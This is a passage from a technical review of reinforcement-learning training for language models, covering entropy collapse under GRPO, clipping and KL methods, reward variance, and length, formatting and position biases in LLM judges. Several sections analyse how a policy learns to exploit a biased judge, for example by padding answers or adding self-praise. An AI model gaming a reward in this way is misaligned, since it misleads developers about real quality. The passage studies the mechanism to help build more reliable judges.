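Jin and colleagues found less support for the formula in five training settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the rank correlation between the covariance and the step-by-step change in entropy was generally small. They attribute this to the derivation's assumption of plain gradient descent, since actual runs use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update. Both results can be right, because Cui and colleagues compared the overall shape of two curves that are high early and low late. The covariance may therefore account for the long decline without predicting individual steps.

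A cruder experiment by Jin and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They trained one copy of the model only on tokens whose advantage was zero or positive, and another only on tokens whose advantage was zero or negative. Entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.015 in the first copy and rose to 0.88 in the second. Sampled tokens are usually likely ones, so penalizing them moves probability to other tokens and raises entropy. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by nearly the same amount in both copies, from 20.4% to 42.3% and 42.7%.

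### Entropy and the variety of answers

To connect entropy to response diversity, Jin and colleagues ran GRPO four times on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with sixteen answers per problem. The runs differed in their *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for being uncertain. The bonus was positive in two runs, zero in one and negative in the fourth, where it pushed entropy down faster.

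They periodically sampled answers to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and measured how much wording the answers shared. For each sequence length from one to five tokens, they divided the number of distinct sequences in the answers by the total number, then multiplied the five fractions together. Answers that repeat each other score close to zero.

The rank correlation between this measure and entropy averaged 0.88 over the four runs and was 0.89 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The run with the largest bonus helps to rule out the possibility that the two correlate only because both decline during training. Its entropy rose continuously in the later stages, and diversity followed a similar path.

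These correlations support the second link of the chain, at least for wording. The measure counts two solutions as diverse even if they use the same method in different words, and it doesn't show which answers are better. During training, though, the policy came to assign higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. This effect was strongest in the run with the negative bonus.

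Jin and colleagues also tested whether a policy has to lose entropy to become more accurate. They measured entropy before training, then applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level. Accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks still rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, and entropy ended at 0.31. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.0%, with entropy at 0.018. The policy trained with the bonus therefore reached about the same accuracy while keeping most of its entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy gains require losing it.

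The run with preserved entropy did worse than ordinary GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark unrelated to the training problems, scoring 6.3% against 12.4%.

### Ways to keep entropy from falling

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability, and it has a large effect on entropy. With the usual upper limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the limit never affects it. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens, whose reinforcement would have raised entropy.

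DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit, a change known as clip-higher. With an upper limit of 28%, the token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch. The difference is small, but it recurs at every step.

The lower limit has the opposite effect because it stops rare tokens from being pushed down further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives both effects by expressing the change in the logits in terms of clipping events. Jin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this derivation. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with accuracy averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

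| Training setting | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit loosened to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit tightened to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
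| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Entropy bonus, starting level as target | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

Entropy was higher without clipping than with the default clipping, so in these runs the upper limit lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it. Entropy also collapsed faster when the runs reused each batch of answers for more updates or trained on fewer problems. With 616 problems instead of about 17,000, entropy ended between 0.02 and 0.03 even with one update per batch.

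Cui and colleagues used the covariance formula to design two more targeted methods. *Clip-Cov* randomly picks 0.02% of tokens from those with very high covariance and excludes them from the update. *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. When entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off near its minimum, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32B version. Clip-higher reached 38.8% and 47.2%. The published averages differ by up to 1.3 points from the plain mean of the seven scores, but recomputing them gives the same gains for KL-Cov.

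It is less clear that the covariance is why these methods work. Jin and colleagues compared Clip-Cov with a version that drops the same proportion of tokens, chosen at random from those with a positive advantage. Clip-Cov preserved more entropy (0.209 against 0.058), but average accuracy was nearly the same (45.0% against 44.9%).

The studies also disagree about the KL penalty. When Cui and colleagues added one, entropy stabilized but accuracy got worse. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, found it useful in a much longer run at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Entropy collapsed early with plain GRPO, but a small KL penalty, clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus each slowed the decline. They combined the KL penalty with clip-higher and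 rejected the adaptive bonus because it needs careful tuning.

They attribute the disagreement to the model each run started from. A base model has to change a great deal to learn to reason at length, and a KL penalty holds it back. Their model had already learned to write long solutions by imitating a stronger one, so it needed to change less. The strength of the penalty probably matters too, since their coefficient was 0.0001, one four-hundredth of the one in the DeepSeekMath runs.

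Even this light penalty eventually dominated the training objective and stalled learning, so they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This seems harmless with a reliable checker, but it would matter with a biased judge, because a KL penalty limits the total effect of a bias only while the reference stays fixed. In the earlier example of a KL penalty, a fixed bonus raised self-praise from 50% of answers to 73% and no further. If training then adopted that policy as the new reference and again ran to completion, the share would rise to 88%, and after a third round to 95%.

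Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are easy to try because the documentation for verl, the training framework all three teams used, includes scripts for them (*Recipe*, 2025). But higher entropy doesn't guarantee better training. *Scaling Up RL* found that tightening the lower clipping limit kept entropy higher but made learning worse, which matches the result in the table. *What Broke & Why* describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and a run with Clip-Cov that did well early before answer length collapsed. Cui and colleagues themselves found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's accuracy.

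Jin and colleagues' results suggest that low entropy reduces coverage, the share of questions solved at least once, more than it reduces average accuracy. Across their nineteen main training settings, final entropy varied sixtyfold, but average accuracy ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%. Coverage was between 67.7% and 71.3% in five of the six settings that ended with entropy below 0.05, and 73.2% in the sixth. In the other thirteen settings, it was between 72.0% and 75.8%. These differences are approximate because the tests are small. One extra question solved on a single AIME paper moves the average by two thirds of a point.

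### From similar answers to equal rewards

If a model fails a question in all 64 attempts, its answers may differ in wording and method but are all equally wrong. The table's last column therefore gives some information about how much the answers vary in quality, at least where quality means correctness.

On the 40 questions of the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions set, the model trained with one update per batch answered correctly 64% of the time and failed every attempt at one question. The model trained with four updates per batch answered correctly 75% of the time but failed every attempt at four questions. On those questions, the quality spread was zero or too small to detect in 64 attempts.

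The same thing happened on IF-Eval, a task outside the training data that tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. After mathematics training with four updates per batch, the model's average success rate rose from 23% to 30%, but the share of prompts on which all 64 attempts failed also rose, from 20% to 30%.

During training, uniform success and uniform failure both produce groups with no reward spread. If a policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ answers in a group receive the same right-or-wrong reward is

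$$p^n + (1-p)^n .$$

At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all eight answers in a group are correct is below 1%. It rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%. Larger groups delay this rise. With sixteen answers, the chances at those three higher success rates are 19%, 44% and 85%.

Such groups drop out of training, and some researchers track their share as the *advantage-collapse rate*. If all prompts were equally difficult and each group had eight responses, a rise in the success rate from 89% to 95% would increase this share from 39% to 66%. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and the share also includes groups from prompts that the policy never solves.

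The share of groups with zero advantage can rise without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose a policy solves every prompt half the time, and training turns it into one that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. Average accuracy stays at 50%, but the share of groups with zero advantage goes from under 1% to 100%. So a rising share may mean that the policy is mastering its prompts, settling on one answer to each, or both.

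Many training runs hide this narrowing because they discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Cui and colleagues did this, and so does DAPO, which calls it *dynamic sampling*. *Scaling Up RL* found that it made learning faster. Each remaining group of eight has at least one right and one wrong answer, so the standard deviation of its rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.5. The average reward spread in the log can therefore look normal even while the trainer discards most of the prompts.

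Groups whose spread is small but not zero cause a different problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that low variance in the rewards slows learning even when the reward model ranks the answers accurately. The covariance rule from the previous section helps to explain the result. A small step raises average quality in proportion to $\text{Cov}(q,s)$, and this can never exceed the quality spread multiplied by the reward spread:

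$$\text{Cov}(q,s) \le \sigma_q\,\sigma_s .$$

Suppose the quality spread is 1.0. One reward model ranks every answer correctly, but its scores have a spread of only 0.1. A second model's scores have a spread of 1.0 but a correlation of just 0.6 with true quality. The push on quality is 0.1 with the first model and 0.6 with the second, so the policy improves six times as fast at first with the second model. But most of the variance in that model's scores is unrelated to quality. If part of that variance comes from a fixed bias, the policy will also learn the bias.

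Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. As a policy's answers become more alike, the spread of the same reward model's scores may shrink, which slows learning when training uses the raw scores. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, raises the learning signal from the accurate model to 1.0 and leaves the other at 0.6. The policy then learns faster from the accurate model, but the division also amplifies any bias or noise in that model's scores.

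Most of these runs use a right-or-wrong checker to set rewards, so a judge's taste can't give equally good answers different scores. The runs provide evidence that entropy and diversity shrink, and indirect evidence that reward spread does too, but they don't measure bias leverage. They also can't show whether the third link holds, because none of them compares how fast quality narrows with how fast an irrelevant feature does.

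Some rewards in *Scaling Up RL* resemble a judge's fractional scores more closely. For programming problems, the reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. Suppose seven programs pass all twenty tests and the eighth passes nineteen. GRPO penalizes the eighth program as heavily as if it had failed every test, as in the earlier example of seven tied answers, though here the small gap reflects a real fault.

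## Judges asked to compare answers of equal quality

Unlike a right-or-wrong checker, a judge can prefer one of two equally good answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five language-model judges with human labels on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. People labelled 97 of the pairs as ties. Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 ties, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B called only 12 to 17 each. Each of those four therefore picked a winner in at least 80 of the 97 pairs.

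A judge can pick the wrong winner without being biased. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from *judgment error*, a failure to assess quality, such as overlooking that an answer gives the square root of 36 as 7. If two answers are equally good, errors should favour the longer one about half the time, so a consistent preference for the longer answer across such pairs is a sign of bias.

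### Where people call a tie

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Five models answered each instruction, and each answer was paired with every other answer to that instruction. For each pair, an annotator chose one answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges then compared the same pairs in the same way, seeing each pair in both orders.

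When the annotator called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, but only from 65.9% to 69.9% across the five criteria. If the answers were equal in quality, the earlier formula for a favoured answer's chance of winning implies a typical length bonus of up to 0.7 times the judge noise.

How many comparisons the finding covers depends on the criterion. Annotators called a tie in 94.6% of safety judgments and 72.4% of truthfulness judgments, since they had little reason to prefer one of two harmless or two accurate answers. They called a tie in only 13.8% of judgments of overall quality, the criterion closest to what a training reward is meant to measure. The finding applies to at most that share of overall-quality comparisons, and to fewer once the judge's own ties are excluded.

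It's less clear that the preference is a bias, because people also tend to choose longer answers. Across all comparisons, judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time and annotators 60.2%, with ties counted as half. Leaving out the ties, annotators picked the longer answer about 70% of the time on overall quality. So when judges chose between answers that annotators had rated as tied, they picked the longer one about as often as annotators did when they had a preference. The judges may have applied a common human preference to pairs that the annotators couldn't separate.

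That explanation fits the average better than it fits the individual languages. In Spanish, annotators with a preference chose the longer answer less than 60% of the time on relevance, naturalness and overall quality, while the judges chose it 79.4% of the time on ties. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer answer 87% of the time on overall quality, while the judges chose it 65.3% of the time on ties.

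The tie labels are also uncertain. Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the label. On naturalness, annotators called a tie in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French ones, probably more because of how they used the label than because of the answers. Some tied answers may therefore differ in quality, and the longer one may contain something useful that the annotator didn't value.

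The preference for length also depended on how much the answers differed in length. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, judges assessing overall quality favoured the longer answer no more than annotators did. They favoured it by 9.1 percentage points more than annotators when it was at least twice as long as the other. This fits the third link of the chain, which requires that the answers still differ in length.

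Using several judges might not solve the problem. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five judges that best matched the annotators all gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In 57% of those cases, the annotator called a tie and all five judges picked the same winner. Either the judges share a preference or they all detected a difference that the annotator missed. A majority vote of the five matched the annotators slightly less well than the best single judge did.

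### Pairs built to tie

Soumik's second test uses 50 questions, each with pairs of answers that should tie by construction, so it doesn't depend on annotators to identify ties. In the length pairs, the short version averages 64 words and the long version 178, and the long version elaborates without adding facts. In the formatting pairs, the same content appears once as plain prose and once in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw the formatting pairs in both orders.

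The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature minus the share for the version without it. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the version with the feature scores 1. If the judge never calls a tie, a score of 0.40 means it picks that version 70% of the time.

The table gives Soumik's scores for the five judges. For three of them, the last column shows how much more often they favoured the longer answer than annotators did in the comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, averaged over languages and criteria.

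| Judge | Formatting score | Length score | Excess preference for longer answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | not tested |

The two studies agree that Llama 3.3 70B favours length, but they disagree about the other two judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the padded versions but stayed close to the annotators on ordinary answers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that a long answer from another model usually contains extra content, which padding lacks. Another is that padding is arguably a fault. If so, the short version is slightly better, Claude's −0.12 reflects good judgment, and the positive scores understate the bias. The negative scores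 are also small, since Claude's amounts to six pairs out of 50 and GPT-4o's to two.

The judge's instructions also affect its biases. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same instruction lowered Claude's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49. The size of a bias therefore depends on the judge, the prompt and the kind of answer, so a developer can't take it from a study that used a different prompt.

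Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama 3.3 70B. To check whether people also prefer formatted answers, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, close to the human figure. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, so any human preference for formatting was weak.

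Readability may still partly explain the judges' preference for formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the formatted version every time on mathematics questions, where headings and lists can help a reader follow the steps. On creative writing, their scores were +0.25 and zero. The same judge could therefore reward formatting heavily on some training prompts and hardly at all on others.

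Soumik also tested pairs that differed in quality, by cutting 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, so they don't favour short answers indiscriminately. But the better answer was always the longer one, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would also pass. The test therefore can't show whether a clear difference in quality outweighs a bias. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark comes closer, because it adds irrelevant features to pairs of answers and counts only the pairs that the judge had ranked correctly beforehand. They report significant biases there too, so a bias can change the outcome even when the answers differ in quality.

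Position had almost no effect when the two answers were identical, with a score of at most 0.04 for every judge. But a tie is unusually easy to recognise when the answers are identical. When the answers differed, Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The effect was strongest in some of the smaller models and close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. This bias can't arise when a judge scores each answer separately.

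### Judge offsets that cancel in training

Some judges also favour answers from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, and in nine the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. Soumik found no consistent pattern of this kind and reported the figures for individual judges only in the released data.

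In GRPO, the policy generates every answer in the group, so if a judge favours answers from a related model, each answer gets the same bonus, which cancels when the group's mean reward is subtracted. The bias can affect training only if some answers resemble the favoured model's style more than others do.

The same cancellation limits what the judge offsets in *CyclicJudge* mean for training. Zhu and colleagues separate each score into the evaluated model's average, the difficulty of the question, the merit of the particular answer, the judge's constant offset and a residual. They conclude that random noise falls as the evaluated models get better, while the variance of the offsets does not. Their MT-Bench results, on a ten-point scale, only partly support this:

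| Evaluated model | Mean score | Variance of judge offsets | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The offsets vary by about the same amount for each of the three strongest models, and less than half as much as for Qwen. On a second benchmark, which simulates mental-health support, the offset variance also falls, from 0.52 for Qwen to between 0.13 and 0.16 for the three strongest. The offsets are still large compared with the differences between a strong model's answers to the same question.

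The choice of judge matters a great deal for leaderboards. On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on which of the five judges scored the answers. In training, however, even a large constant difference between judges' scores cancels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen's answers an average of 5.99 and Llama 3.3 70B gave them 8.39, but if the two judges differed only by this constant, training Qwen with either one would give the same result. A judge's leniency on a particular question cancels too, because all the answers in a group respond to the same question.

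The biases that can affect training are in the other parts of the score. An individual judge's reaction to length is in the residual, along with its leniency on particular questions. A preference for length that all five judges share counts as merit, because the method treats anything they agree on as a property of the answer. Zhu and colleagues' figures therefore can't show whether shared bias grows or shrinks as models improve.

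Including judges' leniency on particular questions in the residual also makes the estimated quality spread too small. The method averages the five judges' scores for each answer, measures how much these averages vary within a question, and subtracts a share of the residual variance. But leniency on a question raises or lowers the scores of all its answers together, so it adds nothing to this variation and should not be subtracted. With five judges, the estimated variance is too low by about a fifth of the variance in question leniency. The estimates of zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may partly result from this subtraction, which makes them weaker evidence that strong models' answers are equally good.

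### Grading against an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that judges preferred neither longer answers nor answers from their own model family. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. For most questions, the judges had a rubric consisting of an official answer, criteria with defined score levels, or both. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in the judges' overall leniency explained 0.2%.

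Neither family of judges favoured its own answers. As a fraction of full marks, the Luna judges scored Claude's answers 0.012 higher than Luna's, and the Claude judges scored them 0.003 higher.

The evidence on length is weaker. For every judge, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin attributes this to completeness, since an answer that meets more of the criteria usually needs more words. As support, Lin notes that Claude's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's, but the two families' average scores differed by less than 0.01. But this compares only two families, and if Luna's answers were slightly better in content, a small length bonus for Claude's would have hidden the difference.

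Lin found the correlation among answers to the same question, which is also what GRPO compares. Whatever its cause, such a correlation within a group would push the policy toward longer answers. The extra length would be harmless if it made the answers more complete, but a policy can also learn to add length without adding content.

Lin's judges are newer than those in the other two studies, scored answers on a scale instead of choosing between two, and usually had a rubric. Any of these differences could explain the absence of visible bias. Lin tested how the rubric affects the scores themselves by having the judges regrade the answers to twelve questions under two reduced conditions.

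When Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answers, almost nothing changed. The share of score variance that reflected differences between answers was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria. When Lin also removed the official answers, this share fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 0.074. The spread between the six writers' answers shrank to 68% of its original size on the median question. It did not shrink where the judges could work out the answer themselves, as on a mathematics question, but fell to between 30% and 36% where they needed the official answer to check the writers' answers.

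The answers were the same in every condition, so their true quality spread didn't change, but the judges could detect less of it. A fixed bonus gains influence whether the true spread or the detected spread shrinks, because the ranking depends on the quality differences that reach the score. If a judge detects only a third of the true difference and its length bonus stays the same, the bonus has three times as much influence relative to quality. Judge bias can therefore also gain weight when the policy's answers still differ in quality but the judge can no longer detect the difference.

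The six questions with no published criteria may illustrate this. Their answers received nearly the same average scores, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 for the other groups of questions. Yet the judges disagreed about as much as they did on questions with detailed criteria. The gap between the most generous and the strictest judge on the same answer was 0.080, compared with 0.085 and 0.092 on those questions. Four of the six questions were essays, though, so the type of question may matter more than the missing criteria.

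A detailed rubric with 26 score levels didn't separate the essays either, and the six writers' scores stayed within 0.04 of one another. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell which were better written. Lin had no human graders, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

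## Travel-planning and research agents: judge scores squeezed into a narrow band

Lin's judges gave nearly the same scores to finished essays by six writers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bunching of scores during training. The policy is an agent that uses software tools to search the web or look up train times before it writes a research report or a travel plan. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

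According to Zhang and colleagues, as the policy improves, its trajectories become more alike, and the judge's scores for a group fall into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The judge's own variability doesn't shrink, so it makes up more of the difference between scores. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then magnifies that variability. Zhang and colleagues call this *discriminative collapse* and blame it for training that stalls or gets worse.

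The measurement covers only one example query. It compares the spread of scores within a group of trajectories, each scored once, with the noise from scoring the same trajectories repeatedly. The noise and the spread were comparable in size. One group is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Showing that the band narrows as the policy improves would require repeating the measurement at several points in a training run.

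For that one group, the comparison understates the problem, because the spread in a single round of scoring already includes the noise. Suppose the single-round spread is 0.036 and the noise is 0.030. Because variances add, the stable differences between trajectories have a spread of only 0.020. If the single-round spread and the noise were equal, there would be no stable differences.

Zhang and colleagues list both the judge's preference for length and randomness in its output as sources of noise. But in their measurement, a stable length bonus would widen the spread in scores between trajectories, not the noise band, so it would look like a real difference in quality.

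### A tournament instead of scores

ArenaRL replaces separate scores with comparisons. For a group of eight, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes one trajectory greedily, always taking the most likely next token, and samples the other seven at random.
2. The judge compares each sampled trajectory with the greedy one and scores both. It does this twice, with the order swapped, and ArenaRL adds up the two scores.
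3. These scores give a provisional ranking of all eight, as in the seeding of a tennis tournament.
4. The trajectories then play elimination rounds, again with both orders in each match. The top seed meets the bottom seed first, so that two strong trajectories are less likely to meet early.
5. The final rank depends on how many rounds a trajectory survived. Average match scores separate those that went out in the same round.
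6. The ranks become rewards, and ArenaRL standardizes these within the group as GRPO does.

With ranks counted from 0 for the winner, the reward in a group of $N$ is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}.$$

Seeding takes seven comparisons and the elimination rounds take another seven. Comparing every pair would take 28. For a group of sixteen, the two stages take 30 comparisons in total, and comparing every pair would take 120.

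Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for whichever trajectory comes first, but not a preference for longer trajectories, because length doesn't depend on order.

Small differences can also have large effects under ranking. In a group of eight, the advantages always run from +1.53 for first place to −1.53 for last, however close the trajectories are. If all eight are equally good, a judge that scores them separately might give them identical scores, leaving the policy unchanged, but a tournament will usually still produce a winner. If four of the eight contain self-praise and the judge always prefers it, those four take the top places, with an average advantage of +0.87. Separate scoring would give each of them an advantage of +1, so the tournament offers almost no protection here. It helps only if the judge detects real differences more reliably when it sees two trajectories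 side by side.

Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind for image generation, Pref-GRPO (2025), which compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. Unlike ranks, win rates reflect how consistently the judge orders the group. If the judge orders eight images consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33, but if every comparison is a coin flip, it is about 0.19. A trainer could use this difference to give less weight to groups the judge can't order consistently, but dividing by the standard deviation removes it.

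### What ArenaRL gained, and from what

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate trajectories from stronger models. They then continued training with GRPO, ArenaRL, or GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens. The win rates below are against reference trajectories from strong commercial models. An attempt at a research report was valid if the model gave a final answer before running out of context, the amount of text it can process at once. The writing score averages three public benchmarks.

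| Training | Travel planning, win rate | Research reports, win rate among valid ones | Research reports, share valid | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The gains are large, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from fixing the narrow band of scores. For GRPO and GSPO, the judge scored only the final answer. For ArenaRL, the same judge was also given the reasoning and tool calls, with a rubric that covered them. ArenaRL's judge therefore had more information, apart from any effect of comparing trajectories in pairs.

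ArenaRL also used more judge calls than GRPO. For a group of sixteen trajectories, it needs 30 comparisons, each judged in both orders, for a total of 60 calls, while scoring each trajectory separately needs 16. A fairer test would average four scores per trajectory for GRPO, which would halve the noise and use about as many calls as ArenaRL, and would let GRPO's judge read the whole trajectory.

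With groups of eight, ranking the trajectories only by their comparison with the greedy one gave a win rate of 27.8% on travel planning. Adding elimination rounds raised it to 32.5%, and comparing every pair gave 32.9%. Most of the improvement over 16.4% was therefore present before the elimination rounds, when the judge only had a reference trajectory next to the one it was scoring. The test set has 250 queries, so each figure has a sampling error of roughly three points. Doubling the group size to sixteen produced the 41.8% in the table.

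The writing tasks don't need tool calls, but ArenaRL still scored 6.7 points higher than GRPO, which suggests that tool calls aren't the whole explanation. ArenaRL scored slightly lower than GSPO on one question-answering subset.

The imitation-trained policy lost about five out of six comparisons on travel planning, and GRPO didn't improve on it. This makes it hard to explain the bunched scores by saying the policy had become too good for its answers to be told apart. If the judge gave its plans between 0.8 and 0.9, it probably scored them too high and missed real flaws. Lin similarly found that scores rose and moved closer together when judges no longer had the official answers. The narrow band may therefore reflect what the judge could detect more than how similar the plans were. If so, a better judge would help, which it couldn't do if the plans were equally good.

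Narrow scores explain the research results even less well, where the share of valid reports fell from 32% to 17%. When 32% of attempts are valid, 95% of groups of eight contain both valid and invalid ones. Unless the training discarded failed attempts or scored them generously, scores within those groups varied widely, and GRPO should have had a clear signal favoring valid reports. Zhang and colleagues suspect that separate scoring rewards length. That would help explain the fall, because longer trajectories run out of context more often, but it could have other causes.

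The evaluation somewhat favours ArenaRL. Qwen3-Max was the judge during ArenaRL's training, and it was also one of the two judges that measured the win rates, along with Claude 4 Sonnet. Both compared whole trajectories in pairs, as in training. A preference that the policy learned from Qwen3-Max would therefore also raise its win rate. Zhang and colleagues address this with a human check, in which people agreed with the judges' verdicts 73.9% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain from 16.4% to 41.8% comes from matching the judge's preferences, but bias could still explain some of the 26% of verdicts that people didn't agree with.

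Forced rankings can help even when all of a policy's answers are poor, because a ranking can still identify the better ones. In another run, which started from Qwen3-8B without the imitation stage, the policy initially won none of its comparisons on the place-search part of travel planning. By step 160 it won 71%.

### Measuring signal and noise in a judge

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic version of the measurement in ArenaRL's example in *Thomson*. They trained general-purpose models at Thomson Reuters, emphasizing legal, tax and journalistic work, and used many different judges as rewards. Before training with a judge, they checked whether it could distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

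They take a fixed sample of prompts with several answers each, and the judge scores every answer several times under identical settings. The variance among repeated scores of one answer, averaged over all answers, is the judge noise $\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$. Training scores each answer only once, so they also calculate the variance to expect within a group when each answer gets one of its scores at random. This is $\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2$, and it contains both the stable differences and the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio follows by subtraction:

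$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2} - 1.$$

Suppose a judge scores three answers twice each on a 100-point scale:

| Answer | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 82 | 80 |
| B | 82 | 86 | 84 |
| C | 86 | 90 | 88 |

Each pair of scores has a variance of 8, so the judge noise is 8. The averages have a variance of 16, and picking one of each answer's two scores at random adds 4, for a total of 20. The squared ratio is $20/8 - 1 = 1.5$, so the ratio is about 1.2. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the answers would get a ratio near zero, and a ratio of 1 means that signal and noise are equally large.

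Now suppose the three answers are equally good, but B is 100 words longer than A, C is 100 words longer than B, and the judge adds 4 points per 100 words. The scores could be exactly the same as in the table, and so could the ratio. The length bonus survives repeated scoring, so the estimator counts it as signal. In the notation of the earlier sections, and with quality and the feature unrelated, the estimator measures

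$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the self-praise example, where the quality spread, bias spread and noise are all 0.1, the squared ratio is 2, compared with 1 without the bias. The bias makes the judge look more reliable, and the squared ratio would still be 1 if the answers were all equally good.

Chen and colleagues separate the reliability of a judge's distinctions from its calibration, meaning whether its score differences match what experts in the subject consider better. Their ratio measures only reliability, and they use it to reject noisy configurations, not to choose the judge with the highest ratio. They report that the ratio predicted whether a reward went up during training. A biased judge would also pass that test, because training can raise a bonus that the judge gives consistently.

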